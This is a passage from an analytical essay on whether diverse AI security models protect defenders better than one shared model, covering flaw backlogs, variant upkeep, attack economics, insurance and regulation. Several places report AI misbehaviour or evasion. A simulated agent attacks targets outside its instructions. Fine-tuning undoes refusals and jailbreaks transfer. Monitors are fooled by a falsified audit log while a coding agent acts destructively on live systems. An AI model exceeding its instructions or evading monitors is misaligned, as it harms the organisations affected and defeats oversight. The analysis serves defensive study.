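| Confirmed by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

Over those months the firms reviewed about 27 candidates a day while the models added about 91. At that pace the firms would need more than three years to review the rest, even if the models found nothing new.

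A second model would add to the backlog of reported flaws without getting more of them fixed. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly, and a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Help Net Security also cites Echo's July survey of more than 80 security leaders in the United States, in which 37% said the biggest barrier to securing the software they depend on was finding more flaws than they could fix. Only 11% planned to make more detection their next investment.

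The high confirmation rate probably overstates the quality of the unchecked reports, because the reviewers prioritized candidates that looked serious. Confirmed flaws can also be less serious than the model rated them. Help Net Security counts 27 published flaws with official identifiers, of which Mythos had overrated 13 and underrated one. Only one of its eight "critical" ratings was upheld. A defender who followed the model's ratings would have fixed some less serious flaws before more serious ones.

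By May Anthropic had sent 1,129 unreviewed reports to maintainers who asked for them, and in October it launched a scanning service that sends such reports to open-source projects that sign up. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the shortage of human reviewers as the bottleneck. The service gets reports out faster, but according to *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026), the projects receive them straight from the model and must check them themselves. VulnCheck found that curl, a widely used data-transfer program, had published 34 such reports. Its maintainers had rejected 19, accepted six as low-severity flaws and not yet judged the other nine.

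False reports can wear volunteers down. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, estimated that fewer than 5% of the reports it received in 2025 were legitimate, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). He shut down curl's bug bounty programme after low-quality reports flooded it. Anthropic's reports to curl seem to be considerably better, but each one still takes time to review. Where reviewers are scarce, a second model may therefore be more useful for checking the first model's findings, as at Cloudflare, than for producing more findings.

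### Looking after many variants

Making variants can take very little time. DeepMTD took about 45 minutes to train 20 new networks for reading road signs. Sardino, a later system from the same team, uses one network to generate the parameters of others in milliseconds. Each generated network was between 94.6% and 96.9% accurate, and a vote among 100 of them beat a 96.6% benchmark by half a percentage point.

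Checking Sardino's networks took longer than making them. Ryan and colleagues note that checking 100 networks took 7.2 seconds, too long for a moving car, so the system uses them unchecked. A company that replaces its malware detector once a month could easily spare the time, but it would struggle to find enough recent attacks with reliable labels to test each variant on.

Labels are a problem for training too. MTDroid retrains its models partly on files it has recently received, but Ryan and colleagues point out that its designers give no method for labelling them. If the system relied on its own verdicts, an attack it had missed would enter the training data as a harmless file, and the next variant would learn to accept it. Any organisation that fine-tunes a detector on its own traffic runs the same risk. An attacker may also be able to delay the replacement of old models by flooding the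 system with so many queries that it has no computing power left to make new ones.

A fine-tuned variant also depends on a base model that its developer will soon replace. AISI dates GPT-5.5 to April 2026, and by December OpenAI had released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2. A vendor keeping a variant of the latest model for each of 1,000 customers would have had to fine-tune and test 3,000 replacements in about eight months. Skipping an update saves that work but could leave customers with a much weaker model, as GPT-5.6 Sol's failures in AISI's test suggest. An open-weight base model at least lets the defender decide when to change, because its developer can't withdraw it.

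A new base model can be more capable and still behave worse in some respects. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its instructions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. AISI ran these simulations with the filters meant to block such actions turned off. A defender that lets an agent work on live systems would still need to repeat its safety tests on every variant each time it replaces the base model.

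Fine-tuning can also undo safety training. AISI notes that people with access to a model's parameters can often easily reverse refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Those people do it on purpose, but a hospital or bank that fine-tunes a model for other reasons also changes the parameters that refusals depend on, and could weaken them by accident. The effect depends on the training data. When Tan and colleagues added examples of proper refusals to theirs, jailbreaks worked less often. A defender should therefore test a fine-tuned model for lost safeguards as well as for accuracy.

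When a variant fails, investigators need to know exactly which version the customer was running, as with diversified programs, so the vendor has to keep old variants after replacing them. Language model failures are harder to investigate because responses vary between runs. Cloudflare found that Mythos Preview could refuse a request in one run and accept it in another. An investigator may need to repeat the input many times to reproduce the failure, and then repeat it on other variants to find out who else is exposed. If a regulator or customer requires approval for each version, the approval work also grows with the number of variants.

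### What an extra supplier exposes

A second scanner can catch attacks that the first one misses, but it also gives attackers a new target, because scanners read hostile input and have flaws of their own. Anthropic's published findings include three high-severity flaws in the antivirus engine ClamAV, all in code that unpacks compressed files, and two in Suricata, which inspects network traffic for signs of intrusion. An attacker may be able to exploit such a flaw by sending the defender a file or message to inspect.

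Suppliers can also suffer break-ins that spread to their customers. If, for illustration, each supplier had a 2% chance of such a breach per year, a customer with one supplier would face a 2% risk and a customer with five would face almost 10%. The real risk depends heavily on what each supplier can access. A service that receives copies of suspicious emails exposes much less than an agent with permission to change a company's code. Defenders can limit the exposure by running an open-weight model on their own computers, so no data goes to its developer.

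A defender with only one supplier also risks losing access to its model. In 2026, according to SC Media, the US government temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. A defender with a second model from another supplier already in place could have kept working if it lost access to the first.

### Which of these costs does AI lower?

AI has reduced the work of adapting tools to a new model. Cloudflare, for example, used Mythos Preview to rebuild its flaw-finding system around that model's strengths. Companies can reduce this work further by building tools that don't depend on any particular model, as Ronen Shetelboim of Cycode, which sells security tools, recommends in SC Media's article. The article gives no figures for the cost of running models from several vendors.

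AI is also taking over some of the checking. Mythos Preview can write a program that triggers a suspected flaw, run it, and try again if it fails. Cloudflare reports that people can judge a finding much faster when it comes with a working demonstration. They still have to answer harder questions, such as how serious the flaw is in practice, which Mythos often got wrong.

Repairs have become faster too, at least for organisations fixing their own code. Anthropic reports that customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after the release of its patching tool. But when Cloudflare let a model write its own patches, a few fixed the original flaw and broke something else. Cloudflare also warns that a company whose tests take a day can't release a fix within two hours unless it skips them. Corrections to a detector have to wait for tests too. If 1,000 customers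 have different variants, the vendor can test them all at once, but it has to investigate each failure separately.

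## Does diversity protect a whole population of defenders or only spread the losses?

Suppose a new attack has a 1% chance of getting past each of 1,000 organisations. If they all run the same detector, the attack has a 99% chance of failing everywhere and a 1% chance of breaching all 1,000. If their detectors fail independently, the attack breaches about 10 organisations. The chance that it breaches none is about 1 in 23,000, and the chance that it breaches more than 20 is below 1 in 500.

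In this example, diversity does not reduce losses on average. The expected number of victims is 10 in both cases, and each organisation's own risk is 1%. Diversity replaces a small chance of widespread breaches with the near certainty of a few. Whether that is an improvement depends on how total damage grows with the number of victims, and on whether the attacker still finds the attack worthwhile.

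### When a few breaches are better than a rare disaster

Damage often grows faster than the number of victims. Suppose specialists can restore 20 organisations a week. Ten victims would all be working again within a week, but 1,000 would take 50 weeks, and the average victim would wait about 25. Organisations with identical defenders would then lose an average of 255 organisation-weeks per attack (a 1% chance of losing 25,500), compared with about 10 for those with independent defenders. The average number of breaches is the same in both cases, but the queue for repairs makes the average loss about 25 times as large when the defenders are identical.

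Survivors can also take over some of the victims' work. If ten hospitals lose their computers, ambulances can go to other hospitals nearby, but not if every hospital has lost its computers. Identical defenders have one advantage in recovery, because a single correction works for all of them, as Cylance's patch did.

### When they are worse

If all 1,000 organisations hold a copy of the same secret, the attacker needs to breach only one of them. The attacker would get the secret 1% of the time if the organisations used identical detectors, and almost every time if their detectors failed independently.

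Diversity can also backfire when one breach opens the way to others. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) describes this risk in enclaves, groups of machines that trust each other more than they trust outsiders. If the machines in an enclave have different flaws, attackers have more ways in and can attack the rest from the first machine they compromise. The paper reports on a 2007 workshop where speakers from industry and academia discussed the risks of a US Air Force plan to put nearly identical software on its desktop computers.

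The effect can be large. Suppose the 1,000 organisations form 20 groups of 50, and a breach of any member opens its whole group.

| What the organisations run | Average number of victims | Chance of at least one breach | Chance that all 1,000 fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same detector everywhere | 10 | 1% | 1% |
| A different detector in every organisation | 395 | over 99.99% | negligible |
| One detector per group, different from the other groups' | 10 | 18% | negligible |

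Giving each group its own detector removes the risk that all the groups fail at once, but it doesn't raise the average level of protection. A bank whose branches trust each other's systems therefore gains little from running a different detector in each branch, but it helps the banking system by using different detectors from other banks.

### How many variants make an attack unprofitable?

A criminal who has to pay for a bypass (a way past the detector) will also consider how much it can earn. Suppose a bypass costs $1 million to develop and each victim yields $10,000. Against 1,000 identical defenders, it earns $10 million. If the defenders are split equally among V variants and each variant needs its own bypass, each bypass earns $10 million/V, so developing one loses money when there are more than 10 variants. If AI cuts the cost of a bypass to $50,000, it takes more than 200 variants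 to make an attack unprofitable.

The number of customers per variant is a more useful guide for a vendor because it doesn't depend on the size of the population. To keep an attack unprofitable, fewer than 100 customers can share a variant if a bypass costs $1 million, and fewer than five if it costs $50,000. If a bypass costs less than $10,000, the attack is profitable even when every customer has a separate variant.

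These figures hold only if every bypass costs the same, but later ones may be much cheaper than the first. When Shehada and Qian's agent adapted Android exploits to a neighbouring kernel version, the median cost was about a tenth of the cost of writing the original. If the first bypass costs $1 million and each further one $50,000, an attacker could beat 20 variants for $1.95 million and collect the full $10 million. The defenders would then need more than 181 variants, rather than 11, to make the attack unprofitable.

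Transfer reduces the number further. If a bypass built for one variant also beats each of the others with probability t, the number of variants that count is

V / (1 + (V − 1)t),

which is the earlier formula for the effective number of models, with t in place of the correlation.

| Chance that a bypass transfers | 10 variants count as | 100 variants count as | 1,000 variants count as |
|---|---|---|---|
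| 0% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 63% | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

With 10% transfer, even 1,000 variants would not quite deter an attacker who pays $1 million for a bypass. Deterring one who pays $50,000 with the same number of variants would require transfer below about 0.4%. Measured rates are far higher, at about 20% for Gmail's secret keys and 63% to 89% for the strongest jailbreaks against fine-tuned language models. At 20%, a single bypass would earn the attacker about $2 million.

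Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, model an attacker who chooses between one organisation and an AI system that many organisations share. The shared system becomes the better target once it has enough users. The number needed rises if the provider protects the system well or the attacker expects severe punishment, and falls if the attacker cares more about doing damage. With the paper's invented figures, an attacker who wants money switches to the shared system at 36 users, while one who wants to cause harm switches at five.

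In the same model, attackers try harder as a shared system gains users. If the chance of a successful attack rises in proportion to the number of users, doubling the users quadruples the average number of victims. The 1,000 identical defenders in the opening example would then face more than a 1% risk, and diversity would prevent some losses as well as spreading them. Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the Federal Reserve but are not writing on its behalf, add that past incidents are a poor guide to this danger. Most were caused by attackers who seek profit and prefer easier targets, so the record contains few attempts on the systems that everyone shares.

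### Two shared failures without an evasion

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty file of detection rules that crashed their Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The disruption was still severe, because many of CrowdStrike's customers were airlines, hospitals and other organisations that the public relies on. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many machines by hand, which created the kind of queue described above.

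Nagaraj and Lee treat a bad update as a common shock, which has the same average effect per organisation no matter how many run the software. Even if CrowdStrike had given every customer a differently trained detection model, but sent them all the same faulty file, the software that read the file could still have crashed everywhere.

Differences in timing do protect against this kind of failure. CrowdStrike said afterwards that it would release such files in stages and give customers more control over when they received them. If 1% of customers get an update first and their machines crash, the vendor can stop the rollout before it reaches the other 99%, but that 99% also waits longer for protection against new attacks.

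The second case began on June 12, 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to disable its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all users worldwide. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, reports that the department cited a reported jailbreak and concerns about foreign access, and that Anthropic complied within hours but disputed the jailbreak's severity. On June 26 the department let about 100 vetted American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Other users went without both models for 19 days, until the withdrawal ended on July 1.

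A second supplier would have helped during those 19 days, but two American suppliers are subject to the same government. Sivesind notes that OpenAI limited early access to GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI may miss different attacks but still become unavailable for the same reason. An open-weight model on the defender's own computers avoids that risk, though the defender has to secure and maintain it. Z.ai released one such model, GLM-5.2, the day after the order.

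### Can sensible choices leave everyone worse off?

An organisation that picks the most accurate detector may harm defenders as a group. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that the same thing can happen in hiring, even without an attacker or an unexpected shock. In their model, two firms hire one person each from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the applicants by its own judgement or use a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

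A simplified example shows how the result arises. Suppose one of three applicants is excellent and the others are useless. A firm's own judgement ranks the excellent applicant first 60% of the time, and the shared algorithm does so 70% of the time. When either method ranks someone else first, all such rankings are equally likely. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring the excellent applicant.

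| | Other firm uses its own judgement | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own judgement | 44% | 40.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 42.5% chance, compared with 44% if neither had adopted it. When the algorithm wrongly ranks somebody else first, the firm that hires second has no independent ranking to correct the mistake.

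The result depends on competition, since two firms can't hire the same person. It doesn't apply directly to email filters, which don't compete for malicious files. It fits flaw finding better, because a second team searching a shared program gains little if its model looks in the same places as the first team's. An attacker can create a similar problem for filters, though. If 1,000 organisations each buy the most accurate filter, whoever beats it stands to gain $10 million, and one organisation switching to another filter reduces that prize by only $10,000.

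Later work disputes how serious the problem is in markets without an attacker. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the most that a hiring market can lose through shared advice and concludes that monoculture poses no grave risk to overall welfare in its model. Raghavan has since assessed monoculture more favourably, concluding with the philosopher Brian Hedden that most objections to it fail and that none is decisive in general.

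One objection to a shared hiring algorithm is that it shuts the same people out of every job. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs is fixed, so the same number of people go without one under any system. They accept that diverse algorithms would let more people through if every firm hired everyone who scored above a fixed threshold, but say this would require more jobs. Malware detectors do use thresholds, and the number of attacks they can let through isn't fixed. An attacker who tries 1,000 different detectors has 1,000 separate chances, which is why at least one organisation in the opening example is almost certain to be breached. Defenders want to shut an attacker out everywhere, even though doing the same to a job applicant seems unfair.

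Hedden and Raghavan also discuss gaming, which resembles evasion in that applicants raise their scores without becoming better candidates. A single algorithm gives everyone the same target, but they point out that diverse algorithms can also encourage an applicant to game just one firm's. They suggest combining many algorithms into one shared ensemble, which could make gaming less worthwhile and use more information, though they doubt whether this is practical. In security, however, an evasion that beats a shared ensemble works against every user, and an attacker can reuse or sell it, whereas an applicant who games a hiring test fills only one job.

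### The case for some uniformity

Security researchers have defended monoculture too, with attackers in mind. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, argue that a uniform system combined with automated diversity is a sensible defense. The Air Force workshop report explains their reasoning in more detail. Many attacks exploit misconfigured settings, and experts can check one standard configuration much more carefully than local staff can check thousands. A uniform system is more exposed to flaws in the software itself, so the report recommended adding memory randomization and similar methods.

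The report also predicted that once standard settings had removed the easy mistakes, attackers would turn to software flaws, and then to the trust between machines. The participants had no data on how common configuration attacks were, so the recommendation relied on their belief that such attacks were the main problem.

Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 warning about Windows, later made a similar case for uniformity. *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010) argues that one operating system set up by experts is much safer than two set up by less skilled people. He adds that two systems are little better than one, because crops and animals get their resilience from hundreds of varieties or millions of different genomes. The attacker's arithmetic supports this point, since two variants only halve the $10 million prize.

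Organisations that use defensive AI could follow part of this advice by running different models while sharing well-tested permissions, logging and alarm procedures. The automated diversity Birman and Schneider had in mind is harder to copy, because useful variants of a detector have to give different verdicts on some files.

### Shared evidence can defeat different models

Different models can still fail together if they all rely on the same information. Nagaraj and Lee give the example of five monitors that read the same audit log, an automatic record of a system's actions. An attacker who falsifies the log misleads all five. They also describe monitors that count a coding agent's destructive operations but don't record which files it changes. If the agent performs the usual number on a company's live product instead of on a test copy, none of these monitors would detect it, however many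 there were. Adding a monitor that checks which files are changed would help more than adding another model that sees only the counts.

Training data can cause the same problem. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether a developer with one dataset can train several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same input. They distinguish failures caused by random choices during training from failures caused by gaps in the data. Retraining with new random choices can make joint failures of the first kind much rarer, but it can't fill gaps in the data.

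Suppose one type of attack makes up 1 in 10,000 examples. A dataset of 10,000 examples has a 37% chance of containing none of that type. If it contains none, every model trained on it will lack evidence about the attack, whether the developer trains two models or 1,000. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 46,000 examples, and to 0.1% about 69,000. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no training method can avoid this need for more data.

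Separate datasets can make joint failures much rarer, because models trained on separate random samples miss any particular attack independently. This independence holds for an input fixed before training, but not when an adaptive attacker studies the finished models and searches for an input that beats them all.

### Who would pay for the variety?

In the opening example, an organisation that switches to a different but equally good detector still has a 1% chance of a breach. It pays for the switch, but most of the benefit goes to everyone who would be harmed if many organisations were breached at once. If the alternative detector misses 2% of attacks, the organisation also doubles its own risk. Most buyers will therefore choose the best detector and hope that others choose different ones.

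Nagaraj and Lee prove, in a model, that firms spend too little on prevention, such as removing an AI agent's power to make irreversible payments, because each firm counts the harm a breach would do to itself but ignores the harm that spreads to others. The shortfall is greatest for the firms whose breaches would spread furthest. Persuading firms to cooperate doesn't solve the problem, because each firm's best choice is the same whatever the others do. In a simulated network of 200 firms, requiring a minimum level of prevention reduced expected harm by 39%. The theorem doesn't cover diversity, but buyers of detectors face a similar incentive.

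Buyers do have a reason to pay for protection against losing access to a model, because they suffer the outage themselves. After the Anthropic withdrawal, Diana Kelley of the AI security company Noma Security told Sivesind that models are easier to swap if organisations keep business rules, access controls and sensitive data outside them. Easier swapping would shorten an outage but add little diversity if everyone still normally used the same leading model or switched to the same backup.

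A vendor is better placed to supply variants, because it can spread the cost over all its customers and would suffer if they all failed at once. But it has no reason to encourage customers to buy from a competitor. Left to themselves, vendors are therefore more likely to produce variants of one product than to create a market with many different products.

Insurers have a more direct interest in variety. Suppose an insurer covers all 1,000 organisations for $1 million each and expects one such attack a year. Its average payout is $10 million whether the customers' detectors are identical or independent. If they are independent, $20 million would cover the claims in all but about 1 year in 600. If they are identical, the insurer would need $1 billion to cover the worst case, in which every customer claims. If holding that money costs 5% a year, this comes to $1,000 per customer for the independent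 group and $50,000 for the identical one. The insurer could pass on some of that saving to customers who choose less common detectors. Nagaraj and Lee leave insurance pricing to future work, but warn that insurance can't undo irreversible harm.

Regulators could require diversity that buyers won't pay for. European Union and British rules already let authorities oversee technology suppliers that many financial firms depend on. In August 2026 Nagaraj and Lee wrote that no such regime had yet designated a company for supplying an AI foundation model. They propose designating these suppliers, limiting how heavily the financial sector can rely on one model, and charging more as reliance grows more concentrated, much as the largest banks have to hold extra capital. They also want supervisors to make diversity among AI monitors an explicit goal.

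A limit on reliance would push some firms towards weaker models, and it would achieve little if the alternatives missed the same attacks. Two vendors may build on the same base model, so counting suppliers isn't enough. In 2008, the Air Force workshop called for research into measuring diversity because there was no principled way to compare uniform and varied systems. For detectors, a regulator could start by asking vendors to test their products on the same new attacks and report which attacks each product missed.
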